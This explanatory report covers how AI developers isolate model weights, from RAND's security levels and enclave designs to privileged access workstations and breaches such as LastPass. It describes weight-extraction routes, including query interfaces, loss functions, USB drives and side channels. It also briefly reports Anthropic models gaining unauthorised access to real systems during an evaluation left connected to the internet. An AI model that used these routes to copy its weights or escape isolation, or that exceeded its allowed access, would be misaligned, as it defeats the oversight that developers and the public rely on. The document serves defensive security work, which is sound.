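# Partial isolation instead of a full air gap for protecting AI model weights

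## What does an air gap do, and why would an AI developer want something less?

An air gap is the complete separation of a computer or network from outside networks, so that data can enter or leave only on physical media, such as a USB drive. Governments keep classified networks behind air gaps. Voting systems and the control systems of power grids are also commonly air-gapped, according to *GoldenJackal APT group with air gap capable tools targets systems* (2024), a notice from the Slovak security company ESET. The method is crude and fairly effective, but it also inconveniences legitimate users, because it stops the network's own engineers as well as hackers from reaching it over the internet.

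Partial isolation means cutting most connections to a protected system but keeping some under control. An organisation might make its administrators pass through a single guarded server, or let data out only over one very slow line. This gives up some of the air gap's protection so that people can get some work done, and whether the tradeoff is good or terrible depends on which connections stay.

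### The weights and the machines that run them

An AI developer probably most needs to protect its model weights, the learned numbers that make up an AI model. Training produces the weights by repeatedly adjusting them using a huge amount of text and other data. To answer a question, the trained model converts the user's words into numbers and runs them through a long series of multiplications with the weights, so anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

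*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), a report by an American research organisation that supplied most of this field's vocabulary, uses costs to explain why someone would steal a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, figures that have long since been exceeded. Generating a thousand tokens, or about 750 words, with a finished model cost less than half a cent. A thief pays only to run the model, but must also work out its architecture, which it may be possible to infer from the structure of the weights.

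In the talk *Security* (2025), Lisa Thiergart, who co-leads a cross-industry task force on the strongest level of AI security, points out that whoever holds stolen weights can also remove the safety training the developer added before release. Nobody can recall a copy once it has leaked. RAND counted at least one irreversible leak, arguably two, of a model that was among the most capable of its time.

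The leading companies do not publish the file sizes of their current models' weights. In 2024, RAND put frontier models in the terabytes, relying on an outside estimate for GPT-4, and expected substantial growth. A model with one trillion weights, at two bytes each, fills two terabytes. This size makes theft harder, because an engineer can memorise a model's architecture but not its weights, and sending terabytes over a network takes time and ought to be detected by monitoring. Size offers much less protection against a person with a drive, since one that holds several terabytes fits in a pocket.

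An inference server, which runs a model to answer users' requests, must hold the weights in usable form. Encryption works well for a copy stored on a disk or moving between data centres, because nobody needs to read that copy, but the chip that does the multiplying needs to read the weights. Some processors can keep data secret from the rest of the machine while they work on it. RAND's experts agreed overwhelmingly that this was the right next step, though in mid-2024 RAND still judged the technique unready for production.

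RAND lists five settings in which weights are held: training, research on large trained models, the company's internal use, service to outside customers, and installations that another organisation runs on its own premises. According to Thiergart, some weights in 2025 were still on researchers' own hardware, including laptops. An air gap around one location does not protect a forgotten copy somewhere else, and RAND treats less secure copies as a separate route to theft.

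### Getting in, reaching the weights, carrying them out

RAND limits its catalogue of 38 attack methods to actions that help a thief "reach, gain access to, and exfiltrate model weights". The thief first gets into the network or the building, perhaps with a stolen password or through a flaw in a server. From there, the thief has to reach the particular machines and gain the permissions that guard the files. The last step is exfiltration, which means taking data out of a protected system without permission. A thief has to complete all three steps, so a defender who could reliably stop any one of them would prevent the theft.

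An air gap protects a network mainly by making it harder to get into. An attacker in another country would ordinarily send a malicious email or probe a neglected server, but an air-gapped network has no outside connection that would allow either. A person or object has to cross the gap instead, which is slower, riskier and more expensive. ESET describes compromising an air-gapped network as much more resource-intensive than breaching an internet-connected one.

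An air gap does almost nothing to stop an intruder who is already inside and moving towards the weights. RAND notes that once an attacker has reached the isolated computer, running illegitimate code there is broadly similar to running it on a connected one. It may even be a little easier, because machines with no connection get updates late. ESET researcher Alexis Dorais-Joncas has warned that air gaps do not stop attackers "from preying on outdated systems or poor employee habits".

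For weights in particular, an air gap matters most when a thief tries to take the data out. With no outbound network connection, the thief has to carry terabytes out on a physical device, past whatever guards and searches the site has. RAND would also restrict data transfer so tightly that even people with approved access could not take large amounts of data out of the room.

An air gap still leaves several routes to the weights open. Employees are already inside, and those who work with the weights only have to carry them out. RAND's experts disagreed about a good deal, but they agreed that insiders are a danger.

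Removable media are another weakness of air gaps. People working on an isolated network still need to bring software in and take results out, and any drive they use could also carry something unauthorized. RAND also describes attackers who try to create a connection by disrupting an important service and waiting for staff, in a hurry to repair it, to plug a debugging device into the isolated system.

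Attackers can also tamper with equipment before it is delivered. The clearest precedent is the Swiss cipher machine manufacturer Crypto AG, which the CIA and German intelligence secretly owned. Over several decades, they used its products to obtain classified information from dozens of countries. Customers could not have prevented this by disconnecting the machines from a network. For model weights, an air gap would still have some value, because tampered equipment needs a way to send out what it steals.

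A more exotic risk is that someone with the right equipment can sometimes recover data from the radio signals, sound and fluctuations in power use that computers give off. According to RAND, many experts think such leaks are far too slow to carry a whole set of weights. But they could still expose a decryption key, which is tiny and is all a thief would need after stealing an encrypted copy of the weights.

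### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

How much of this a developer should worry about depends on which attackers it expects. RAND sorted attackers into five tiers of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each as the protection that would stop the matching tier. Each safeguard in the last column is one example from a long list.

| Tier | Rough resources for one operation | Example attacker | Level that should stop it | Example safeguard new at that level |
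|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with some expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyist hacker | SL1 | Multifactor login |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Professional hacker working alone | SL2 | Weights on servers only, never on local devices |
| OC3 | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders with far less money but real access | Criminal hacking group; disgruntled employee | SL3 | Staff use the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
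| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state support | Leading state-sponsored group | SL4 | Limits in hardware on how fast data can leave |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists years ahead of public knowledge, several years, up to $1 billion | One of the few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 | Stored weights on a completely isolated network |

The levels are cumulative. RAND says a system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" the corresponding tier of attackers, but says only that an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most operations by the top tier, and that nobody could achieve SL5 at the time. Complete isolation first appears at SL5. SL4 requires isolated storage, reduced communication and a hardware cap on output, which amount to partial isolation.

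These are expert judgments. The 32 people RAND interviewed largely agreed about SL1 and SL2, but their opinions on the higher levels ranged from the view that SL3 measures would already stop everyone to the view that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Nobody has settled this disagreement, and it is hard to see how anyone could in public.

The scale also dates from 2024, which is a long time ago in this field. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), reprinted the attacker tiers without revision. Those tiers measure an operation by its human specialists and budget, but AI models now do part of the specialists' work. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, argues that the strongest models may already rival some of the most sophisticated attackers, and reports that the time from discovering a vulnerability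 to confirming a working exploit fell from 9.7 months in 2022 to 10 hours. If that is even roughly right, $10,000 buys a much better attack than RAND's panel had in mind, and a company that meets the SL3 checklist may no longer be safe from every attacker whose budget falls in OC3.

### Where the companies stand

No company publishes an audited security level, so public estimates rest on informed impressions. In May 2025 Thiergart guessed that most frontier labs were just finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, that perhaps a few were starting on SL4, and that some others were well behind. A year later *Closing the AI Security Gap* put frontier companies at roughly SL3.

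The most recent estimate is from the Financial Times of 4 December 2026, in which two people familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below SL3, according to Faisal (2026), *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and OpenAI Systems Highly Vulnerable to Nation-State Hackers, FT Reports* (2026) adds that security reviews had identified a potential exposure to catastrophic misuse. Two anonymous sources are weak evidence, but their estimate fits earlier ones, and SL3 or slightly under is the best guess available. In RAND's terms, that means reasonable protection against criminals and insiders but no dependable protection against a capable state.

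*Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that Anthropic already limits which programs may run on its systems and caps outbound bandwidth. Both are SL4-type measures, although SL4 requires the cap to be enforced in hardware and Anthropic enforces it in the network. In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of the company's next model would be delayed by at least six weeks. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the explanation that the time would go primarily to securing the model's weights and aligning the model.

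SL5 is much further off. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first version of a standard for it. But the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, observed in an essay calling for a national effort on AI security that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against the best state attackers. An earlier report, covered in TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*, came to much the same conclusion about the data centres and the labs themselves.

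### How air gaps have failed

The best public record of breached air gaps is a survey by ESET (2021) of every known family of malware designed for air-gapped networks. ESET counted 17 over about 15 years, all used for espionage and all moving data by USB drive. Usually, the attackers first infected an internet-connected computer at the target organisation. An employee then used a USB drive on that computer, carried it to the air-gapped network, and later brought it back with stolen files on it. In rarer cases, the attack involved no connected computer, and someone on site seems to have handled the drive. About half of the families could bring data out but gave the attackers no way to send new instructions in.

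Two older cases show the harm such a crossing can do. In 2008, malware known as Agent.btz infected the US Department of Defense. RAND says it came from a USB device found in a parking lot on a base in the Middle East, and that the episode led to the creation of US Cyber Command. Stuxnet, the malware that sabotaged Iran's nuclear programme, reached its target when a mechanic allegedly plugged in a USB device, according to a 2019 press report that RAND cites.

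Attackers have kept using USB drives since the survey. In 2024 ESET described GoldenJackal, an espionage group that targets machines with no internet connection. TechRadar's *European government systems hit by air-gap malware attack* reports at least three breaches involving USB drives and stolen data. Researchers have demonstrated many ways to get data across an air gap through sound, radio or stray signals from cables, but ESET found no actual or suspected use of these methods among the 17 families. A developer with a limited budget should probably guard against USB drives first.

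The count of 17 is certainly too low. ESET learns of new malware from the computers that run its products, and machines behind an air gap send it no data. Several of the families had been active for years before anyone exposed them. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of never became public. Nobody counts the air gaps that held, so the failure rate can't be calculated.

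ESET attributes all the known malware families that cross air gaps to advanced persistent threats, which are patient, well-resourced groups that usually work for a state. Criminals attack nearly everything else but apparently have not found air-gapped systems worth the effort. In RAND's terms, an air gap seems to keep out most outsiders below OC4 and make attacks harder for the rest.

Air gaps can also fail without an attacker. Many Secret and Top Secret networks, which are among the most carefully run isolated systems, test automatically for connections that should not exist. One of RAND's experts estimated that such networks have about 300 unintended communication events a year. A fair comparison with partial isolation therefore has to include the accidental connections that occur in real air gaps.

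Model weights are also harder to carry out than documents because they are much larger. Stolen documents can fit in the spare space on an employee's memory stick, but a frontier model takes up terabytes, so a thief would need many trips with an ordinary stick or one deliberate trip with a large drive. All the known cases relied on an unwitting employee to do the carrying. That method would work badly for weights, but an insider who knew what was on the drive would not have this problem.

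### Why a total cut is hard for a model in use

A copy of the weights that nobody is using is easy to air-gap. The developer writes it to disks, encrypts it, locks the disks in a guarded room and brings them out when needed. RAND's SL5 requires roughly this for weights, which must be kept in a completely isolated setup "except for production use".

Revenue from production use funds a developer's other work. Customers around the world send requests at all hours, and an inference server has to receive and answer each one while holding the weights in usable form. Any channel that carries the answers out connects the server to the outside. RAND's basic assumptions about these models include high online availability, which it concedes limits how far they can be isolated in a commercial setting. Thiergart's talk left open whether inference can continue at SL5 at all.

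RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from August 2026, offers a partial answer. It sets out a design for purpose-built SL5 sites that can still serve models, with one-way links between strictly separated parts of the system. The design requires limited connectivity and fixed software, which would be tolerable for a finished model with a stable use but is a poor fit for a product that its developer changes every few weeks.

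Training does not serve customers in real time, so a company could in principle run it behind an air gap. In practice, training depends on a lot of outside software, and IFP estimates that a leading lab's codebase can run to billions of lines. Staff would have to carry every update and urgent repair across the gap on physical media. When IFP proposed small pilot facilities to test the strongest protections, it had them support inference but not pretraining.

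Research is even harder to do behind an air gap, because staff fine-tune large models, test them and study how they work from laptops and offices far from the data centre. *Implications of the AI Security Gap* warns that security strong enough to stop a state attacker would greatly slow both safety and capabilities research. Some of RAND's experts held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a deep cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

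RAND's proposal for resolving that disagreement starts from how people use weights. Most tasks do not require anyone to read the full files. A customer needs the model's answers, and a researcher often needs only to run the model on a test and see the scores. If the weights stay on a few guarded machines and people use them only through narrow interfaces, many more people can work with a model than could be allowed to copy it. Even this approach was hotly debated, notably over whether a cap on outgoing data is an excellent defence or a useless and harmful one.

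## Can the weights sit in a small isolated network while most work stays outside it?

Yes, most of a lab's work can stay outside the isolated network. Security engineers call a small, separately guarded network inside a larger one an enclave. The developer puts the weights there, along with the machines that compute with them, and leaves email, meetings, laptops and most programming outside. Research on a model's internals is harder to keep outside, because the people who do it often want to handle the weights directly.

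### Setting up the enclave

The developer first gathers the weights into a small number of centrally managed places, as RAND calls for at SL3. Training, research and production can each have a copy, but a researcher can't make another one for convenience. The machines that hold the weights or their decryption keys are used for nothing else. The developer also doesn't share these machines with other companies, which rules out ordinary cloud server rental.

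Nearly everything else stays outside, including the HR system, the web browser and any model too weak to be worth stealing. RAND also bars all third-party services from accessing the weights. Any software with access to the weights might contain a flaw, and RAND quotes security researcher Mark Dowd as saying that with a persistent attacker "the attack surface is the vulnerability". The attack surface is everything an attacker could try to break into, so a program is safest when it has no connection to the weights.

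Code, training data and users' requests still have to enter the isolated network, and answers, test scores and progress logs have to leave it. Code needs the most scrutiny because a program running next to the weights could copy them. SL3 requires at least two people to approve any change to sensitive code, with no override for urgent changes, and security staff review sensitive actions before they take effect. SL4 adds a delay of at least a day or so between proposal and approval. Otherwise, an attacker who had taken over several employees' computers could propose a change and approve it overnight.

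Occasionally a full copy of the weights also has to leave the isolated network, for example when the company opens a new data centre. RAND recommends that several people approve each such transfer, including a senior executive such as the chief information security officer. The approvers set the number of copies in advance, and every copy stays under the same controls as the original.

### Who needs the weights and who only needs answers

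The table sorts a lab's main activities by whether the person doing them needs the weights or only the model's outputs. Some entries are judgment calls because labs work differently.

| Work | What the person needs | Where the person can work |
|---|---|---|
| Public service | Answers | Outside |
| Evaluation (testing what a model can and will do) | Answers and scores | Outside, except for tests that examine the model's internals |
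| Fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) | The model's outputs and a way to send corrections back | Outside, through a special interface |
| Pretraining (the main training run) | Progress logs and the ability to adjust or restart the run | Mostly outside, while the training software runs inside |
| Debugging | Error messages, and occasionally the weights | Outside, until the fault turns out to be in the weights |
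| Interpretability (working out how a model produces its answers) | Often the weights, or huge records of the model's internal activity | Inside, or outside with approved programs sent in |

During pretraining, the isolated network may fill a whole data centre, because a large run keeps rewriting the weights across thousands of chips and all of those chips have to be inside. The developer can still limit how much software the network contains and how many people control it.

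Interpretability research is hard to do from outside the isolated network, even when the researcher never opens the weights file. Suppose a model has 100 layers, each producing 10,000 numbers for every token, at two bytes a number. Saving them all for a million tokens takes two terabytes, as much as a trillion weights stored at the same precision. A limit on outgoing data strict enough to keep the weights in would also keep those records in, so the researcher has to analyse them inside the network and send out only the results.

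### Using the weights without being able to copy them

RAND's central rule at SL3 is that nobody, however senior, may read a copy of the weights directly. Authorised staff use the weights only through a software interface that makes copying hard, and RAND suggests three ways to build one.

Alternative A is a set of services that the security team has reviewed and certified as difficult to abuse. The simplest is the one customers use, which takes in text and returns the model's tokens. Certification is hard because a service that seems harmless can still leak the whole model. For example, if a tool returns the single weight at any position a researcher requests, a million requests a second would extract a trillion-weight model in under 12 days. Reviewers have to consider what someone could extract through a huge number of requests, because checking that the code never copies the whole file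 would not catch this kind of leak.

Training tools have a similar problem that is easier to overlook. During training, a formula called a loss function scores how far the model's output is from the desired one, and researchers like to write their own. RAND warns that an engineer can easily extract the weights through a service that runs the model with any loss function the user supplies and returns the score.

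For fine-tuning, RAND suggests splitting the calculation across the boundary:

1. The researcher's computer turns the training text into embedding vectors, which are lists of numbers representing the tokens, and sends them into the enclave.
2. The machines inside run these through the model (the forward pass) and return only the final layer's results.
3. The researcher's computer scores the results with whatever loss function the researcher likes. It then works out the gradients, which are numbers showing how each result should change to reduce the error, and sends them in.
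4. The machines inside carry the gradients backwards through the layers and return only the gradients of the original inputs. Any change to the weights happens inside.

This lets the researcher choose any loss function, but the function runs on a computer that has never held the weights. Only trusted researchers would get this interface, because the outputs still carry some information about the weights. RAND lists preventing extraction through gradients and inference results among the open questions in its discussion of a stricter hardware design for SL5.

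Alternative A also does nothing to stop someone from using a model without authorization, which doesn't require stealing the weights. In April 2026, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that a group of outsiders had been regularly using Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, through the environment of one of Anthropic's vendors. They reportedly got in with the credentials of a contractor who evaluated Anthropic's models. Anthropic said it had no indication that the activity went beyond the vendor or affected its own systems. Unauthorized use is harmful, but much less so than stolen weights, because a company can cut off an account but can't recall a copy of the weights.

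RAND's alternative B lets staff run any code next to the weights but limits how much data comes back. Alternative C removes that limit and relies on physical isolation, in effect putting a small air gap around the few people who need the most freedom. Engineers can run arbitrary code and view unlimited output, but only on an isolated computer or network with USB, Bluetooth and every other external connection disabled. Guards make sure that no storage device enters or leaves the room.

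RAND considers alternative C promising for the most flexible work, though more expensive than the others and harder to scale. It depends on people being unable to carry much out in their heads or on paper, which is a very safe assumption when the weights are terabytes of numbers. It also depends on searching people well enough, which is less certain. RAND expects it to become harder to be sure that nobody is carrying a digital device, and one pocket-sized drive is enough to take the weights out.

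Most labs would have to change how they work to adopt this approach. RAND notes that many existing workflows, including popular debugging and interpretability software, fit none of the three alternatives because they give the user full access to the weights. A lab that adopted the approach would have to rebuild those tools or move their users into the isolated room.

### How many people get in

RAND also limits how many people may have each kind of access at SL3:

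| Kind of access | Maximum number of people |
|---|---|
| Running arbitrary code on the weights, with limited output | 100 |
| Working directly with the weights on an isolated network | 50 |
| Making copies of the weights | 20 |

Permissions expire, so staff have to renew them periodically. Ordinary use of the model has no such limit, since it is open even to the public.

The caps look like round-figure judgments, and they fall between the positions of two groups of RAND's experts. One group thought access had to fall to the low tens, and the caps do that for copying, the most dangerous permission. They also let 100 researchers experiment, which partly meets the concern of the experts who thought such a deep cut unworkable. This would still be a big change for a lab where several hundred people now handle the weights directly. The caps also protect less against outside attackers than they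 seem to, because an attacker who takes over the account of one of the 20 gains that person's powers. The rules on joint approval have to cover that case.

### The protected setup at SL4

At SL3, the interface is software running on ordinary computers. Against OC4 attackers, RAND no longer trusts software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points, so at SL4 it puts the weights in a "protected setup" that is physically separate from the outside world except for a few defined connections. The setup may be one machine or an entire data centre. If it is a data centre, the company's offices count as the outside world.

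All traffic between the protected setup and the rest of the world goes through specialised hardware that cannot run arbitrary code. These deliberately simple devices only pass along requests for inference and, if necessary, for training or fine-tuning, so researchers cannot quickly write a new kind of query. A hardware limit also caps the total output of all network connections, whereas the SL3 cap covered only some interfaces.

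Staff remove the machines' cameras, speakers and Wi-Fi parts, and either remove the USB ports or fill them with epoxy. Nobody may bring a phone or laptop near the machines. Guards and digital systems watch every way in, so even two people acting together can't enter without someone else's approval. RAND suspects that a standard cloud service can't meet these requirements, though a more customized one might.

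SL4 is also much more restrictive about software. Only allowlisted programs may run on devices with access, and each must first pass a thorough security review. RAND thinks the popular machine-learning platforms would probably fail because they depend on so much other code. A lab would have to put great effort into securing them or write its own.

One of the cheaper SL4 measures tests whether the isolation works. The developer places a program inside the protected setup that keeps trying to copy itself and contact a server on the internet. If it ever succeeds, the isolation has failed, and the security team can learn of the failure before a thief does.

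Such a test could have helped Anthropic in 2026, on a different boundary. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between the company and a testing partner left a cybersecurity evaluation environment connected to the internet. Some of Anthropic's strongest models then gained unauthorised access to real systems. The earliest incidents date to April, and the company stopped the evaluations on 23 July. Anthropic says that the evaluations run on dedicated infrastructure with no access to its sensitive internal systems or customer data. If so, the tests were isolated from those systems, but people had only assumed that they were also isolated from the internet.

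### Enclaves inside an air gap

RAND expects that at SL5, training and at least the research that needs direct access to the weights will run on a completely isolated network. The draft SL5 Standard by Thiergart and colleagues, dated March 2026, develops this into a plan with two nested boundaries. The outer boundary is an air gap around the SL5 Network, which covers model development, training and the company's internal use of its models. Inside that network, weight enclaves contain the systems that work directly with the most sensitive models.

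In this design, the partially isolated enclave sits inside the SL5 Network, which is fully air-gapped. Code and requests pass between the enclave and the rest of the network through controlled interfaces, with a hard limit on how much data can leave the enclave. Any data that leaks past that limit is still on a network with no external connections, so a remote attacker has to defeat both boundaries.

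The drawback is that work outside the enclave still happens behind an air gap. Thiergart and colleagues allow the SL5 Network to include remote offices, in San Francisco for example, but every place with access must meet standards adapted from those for US intelligence facilities, which rules out working from home. The standards require shielding against radio leaks, ban wireless devices, and generally don't allow windows. Two authorised people must be present at all times.

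Only tested and cryptographically signed code may run inside an enclave, and Thiergart and colleagues ban interactive coding there. This is stricter than RAND's alternative C, which lets engineers in the isolated room try whatever they like. An interpretability researcher would have to write the analysis outside the enclave, have it tested and signed, send it in and wait.

Faster, messier work happens in the wider SL5 Network, including experiments that AI models write and run themselves on confined machines with few privileges. Less sensitive models also stay outside the enclaves. To save bandwidth, Thiergart and colleagues suggest that the strongest model, inside an enclave, could send out only a high-level plan for an experiment, which weaker models outside would carry out. This would let the strongest model influence what runs outside the enclave, and the current draft contains no measures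 aimed specifically at a misaligned model.

Outside data first enters a physically separate staging area. Automated tools screen it for material meant to corrupt a model, and people review what the tools flag. Thiergart and colleagues concede that the best available screening is not enough against sophisticated adversaries, which is a serious weakness for a network built to take in enormous amounts of text.

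### Why training may have to stay at one site

Each weight enclave must fit in a single facility, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. The wider SL5 Network can span several sites. Traffic between sites passes through at least two encryption devices in a row, made by different suppliers, so that a flaw in one supplier's product does not expose the data. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether even this can make a long-distance link safe against a state. It is also debatable whether a network that runs between cities counts as air-gapped, since its encrypted traffic leaves the building.

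A transfer between enclaves that exceeds the output limit has to travel on encrypted physical media. This is fine for occasionally moving a finished model to a second data centre, but it works very badly for training across several sites. In that kind of training, each site processes its own share of the data and then exchanges proposed corrections to the weights with the others, normally after every step. There is one correction per weight, so for a trillion-weight model at two bytes per correction, each site has to send about two terabytes in a full exchange.

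The corrections are therefore about as large as the weights, and an output limit tight enough to stop the weights from leaving will also stop the corrections. The corrections would have to travel between sites on drives. Thiergart and colleagues say that such training may be infeasible, or may need methods very different from current ones. Their one example, which they call speculative, is reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) in which the sites synchronise once a day by courier. Unless someone makes multi-site training work, a developer at SL5 would need the power and chips for its largest runs in one place.

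The plan also leaves out customers, since the SL5 Network has no publicly accessible parts. Thiergart and colleagues mainly have in mind a lab close to fully automating AI research, whose models would be valuable increasingly for their internal use. A company that sells access to the same model needs another way to serve customers, such as purpose-built inference sites or special hardware that never releases the weights.

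This design is version 0.1. The task force behind it wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to activate it within six months of deciding to. The task force has not yet decided whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

### The October 2026 intrusion at Anthropic

The best recent evidence on separation at a frontier lab comes from an intrusion at Anthropic. On 26 October 2026, Cathedral, a months-old security startup, disclosed that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's internal business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that they got in through third-party software for sales, HR and IT. Cathedral said the agents reached salary and job-offer details, meeting transcripts, and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed access to a limited set of systems and said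 the intruders never reached customer conversations, source code or model weights.

The 12-hour figure may understate how long the attackers needed. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and gave up before turning to the business software. Anthropic also says that its monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. Both companies have an interest in how the story is told, since Cathedral sells security and investors value it at $1.4 billion, while Anthropic has a reputation to protect. No independent party has settled the dispute.

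The outcome is what one would expect if the weights were separate from the sales and HR software. A company that kept everything on one flat network with the same logins would have fared much worse in October. But the outcome is weak evidence that the separation would survive a determined attack. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to the absolute minimum, so its agents may never have tried to get from the business systems to the weights, whereas a state's hackers would have tried and would have had months to do it.

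The intrusion also showed that even an enclave with a perfect boundary protects only what is inside it. Anthropic's staff were discussing its advanced models on Slack, which was outside. A single message can contain a good idea for training a model, and salary details could help a foreign intelligence service decide which employee to offer money. Thiergart and colleagues count AI research itself among the assets that SL5 must protect. This is a large part of the reason for putting a second boundary around the researchers as well as one around the weights.

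## How can administrators reach the protected systems without letting attackers in behind them?

Administrators have to replace failed machines inside an enclave, install its software and restart crashed training runs. They usually connect remotely, with accounts that can do far more than a researcher's interface allows. An administrator of the storage servers may be able to copy the weights file directly.

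This makes administrators an obvious target. The Australian Cyber Security Centre cites the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures, in which attackers used compromised privileged accounts to steal a large amount of data, including intellectual property. They also installed malware that wiped hard drives.

Two controls secure administrators' access. Administrators work from a privileged access workstation, a locked-down computer used only for administering sensitive systems, and every connection from there to the protected machines has to pass through a jump server. Companies often buy the jump server and skip the workstation, which is a mistake.

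### Why the email computer must not control the weights

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) uses the term "browse-up" for administering a system from a device that deserves less trust than the system. NCSC's *Security architecture anti-patterns*, a 2019 paper on common design mistakes, counts any device that browses the web or reads outside email as untrusted, which includes nearly every work laptop.

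Malware that controls an administrator's laptop can take over any remote session opened from it, because the session software runs on top of the system the malware controls. The malware can record what the administrator types, watch the screen and send its own commands. The server accepts those commands because they arrive through a session that the right person opened. A second login factor, such as a code or a hardware key, doesn't solve this, because the attacker can wait until the administrator has logged in. NCSC compares this attack to the hijacking of online banking sessions.

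According to Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy*, everything that a system's security depends on must be as trustworthy as the system itself. Microsoft calls this the clean source principle. If the company's ordinary IT department can push software to the administrators' computers, then the security of the weights depends on that department. It also depends on the service that checks logins.

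NCSC's remedy is to reverse the arrangement, which it calls "browse-down". The administrator's own computer is kept clean, and email and web browsing run in a separate virtual machine on it or on a remote computer whose screen it displays. Malware that arrives by email is then confined to that virtual machine or remote computer. It might still break out into the clean system, but that is much harder than reading the keystrokes of a computer it already controls.

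### What comes off the machine, and how it is tied to a person

Microsoft's guidance removes most of the features that make a computer convenient to use. The table lists the restrictions from Microsoft's *Use privileged access workstations* and *Configure Privileged Access Workstations*, and the route each one closes to attackers.

| Removed or blocked | Route it closes |
|---|---|
| Web browsing and general internet access | Malicious pages and downloads; a direct line out for malware |
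| Email | Infected attachments and links to fake login pages |
| Wireless connections | Attackers within radio range |
| External USB devices | Malware coming in on a drive, files going out on one |
| All programs except those on an allowlist | Flaws in software that administrators don't need |
| Sign-in by ordinary accounts | Attackers who hold some other employee's password |

The workstation also encrypts its disk, so a thief who steals it gets little, and it shields stored logins from other programs.

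A secure workstation does little good if the administrator can do the same work from a compromised one. The company therefore has to control who can administer which systems, and from which workstations. It enrols each workstation in a central register and lists the people who may use it. When someone tries to administer a server, the login service checks both the person and the device, and refuses an authorised person using an unregistered computer. The servers also reject administrative connections from ordinary workstations. Microsoft's *Privileged access deployment* sets up separate groups for the registered machines, the people who manage them and a few emergency accounts. The people who manage the workstations need as much protection as anyone, since they decide what runs on those machines.

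NCSC published principles for these workstations in *Privileged access workstations* (2025). Its 2026 guidance for industrial control systems, *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)*, produced with agencies from six other countries, advises organisations to allow administration only from such machines where possible. It also suggests that requiring an administrator to be physically present may be right for the most critical security controls. A lab could apply this to the device that limits how much data leaves the enclave, so that nobody could loosen the limit remotely.

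### The LastPass breach

The 2022 theft from LastPass, a company that stores customers' passwords in encrypted vaults, is a very clear case for the dedicated workstation. Attackers had broken into the company's development environment, and that intrusion ended on 12 August. According to *LastPass breach update* (2023), a security researcher's analysis, the attackers learned from the intrusion that only four engineers had access to the keys for the company's backups in Amazon's cloud. The engineers kept those keys in LastPass's own corporate vault.

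The attackers targeted the home computer of one of the four. Dark Reading's *LastPass DevOps Engineer Targeted for Cloud Decryption Keys* (2023) reports that they exploited a security flaw in a media player on the computer to install a keylogger, which records everything the user types. The engineer had multifactor login, but TechTarget's *LastPass breach tied to hack of engineer's home computer* quotes the company's explanation that the attackers captured the master password as the engineer typed it, after the extra login check. They then opened the corporate vault, exported its contents and used the keys in it to copy backups of customers' data and encrypted vaults.

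According to LastPass's dates, cited in MakeUseOf's *LastPass Reports DevOp Engineer Computer Breach*, this second campaign lasted about ten weeks, until 26 October. An automated alert from Amazon's monitoring service led to its discovery.

A privileged access workstation would have blocked this at two points. Its allowlist of administrative tools would have excluded the flawed media player that the attackers exploited. More importantly, a vault that opened only for registered workstations would have rejected the home computer, even with the correct password. Buying four locked-down laptops without adding that rule would not have stopped the attack, because the engineer could still have logged in from the home computer. Microsoft's *Implement privileged access* similarly treats the person, device, interface, target and monitoring as a single path to secure from end to end.

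Dedicated workstations wouldn't have prevented the earlier intrusion, from which the attackers learned whom to target. Four people had access, well under RAND's SL3 limit of 20 who may copy weights, and the short list mainly made it easier to choose a victim. Cutting the number of people with access reduces the chance that one of them is a thief, but it does much less against outsiders unless each remaining person is hard to impersonate.

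### Who gets a workstation

Organisations that use these machines don't give them to everyone with elevated permissions. The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) sorts administrators into four tiers by how much damage their accounts could do. An attacker who compromised a tier 0 account would control the whole organisation, while tier 3 covers limited jobs such as resetting passwords. DWP's *Privileged Users Security Policy* requires a dedicated workstation only for work in tiers 0 and 1.

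For a lab, the storage servers, the keys that decrypt the weights and the login system would belong in the top two tiers. If help-desk staff can reset a storage administrator's password, the help desk is effectively tier 0, because an attacker who takes over a help-desk account may be one step from the weights. The lab should either give the desk dedicated workstations or, more cheaply, stop it from changing administrators' accounts.

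Microsoft's experience suggests that the number of locked-down devices needed isn't the obstacle. Microsoft's *SFI September 2024 progress report* (2024) lists more than 15,000 new ones in three months. By April 2025 the company had deployed 98,000 for reaching sensitive production systems, according to Campus Technology's *Microsoft Announces Security Advancements* (2025). TechRadar's *Microsoft says that it is making progress in its Secure Future Initiative* reports that the company had also moved 28,000 high-risk users to secure virtual machines.

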